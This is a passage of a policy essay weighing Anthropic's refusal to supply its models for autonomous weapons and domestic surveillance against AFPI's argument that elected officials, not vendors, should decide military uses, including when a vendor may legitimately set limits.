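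Anthropic accepts more of this argument than its critics suggest. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. In his view, declining to supply a product for a certain use is not a military decision. The Pentagon can still use another company's model, or people, for the same purpose. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has a duty to say so, and Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

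AFPI has a good answer on reliability, since the Pentagon runs its own tests and its officers are responsible for the result, but its answer on surveillance is weaker. Accountability requires someone outside the executive branch to know what it is doing, and two months after the May agreements a senator was still asking to see their terms. If the Pentagon alone decides which uses are lawful and keeps the contracts secret, voters have little to judge, though they at least learn that there is an issue to debate when a company openly refuses.

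The two sides come closest to agreeing on when a vendor may set limits. Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei says he does not want to intervene in individual operations. Elected officials stay in charge if the vendor states its limits before the client signs, because they can buy elsewhere, but not if the vendor adds a limit on day 10 of a war. By that test, Anthropic's two bans were legitimate, and the developer in the example above would be in the wrong unless the contract had clearly excluded such an attack. The test is harder to apply when there is only one capable supplier, because a client that cannot buy elsewhere has not really accepted the terms.

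The full appeals court may still rehear the legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

AFPI's principle would do little for the small state with the drones. By AFPI's reasoning, the state's own elected government should decide whether to attack the power station. But the officials who could order the developer to cut the state off answer to American voters, and the state's citizens have no more say over those officials than over the company.
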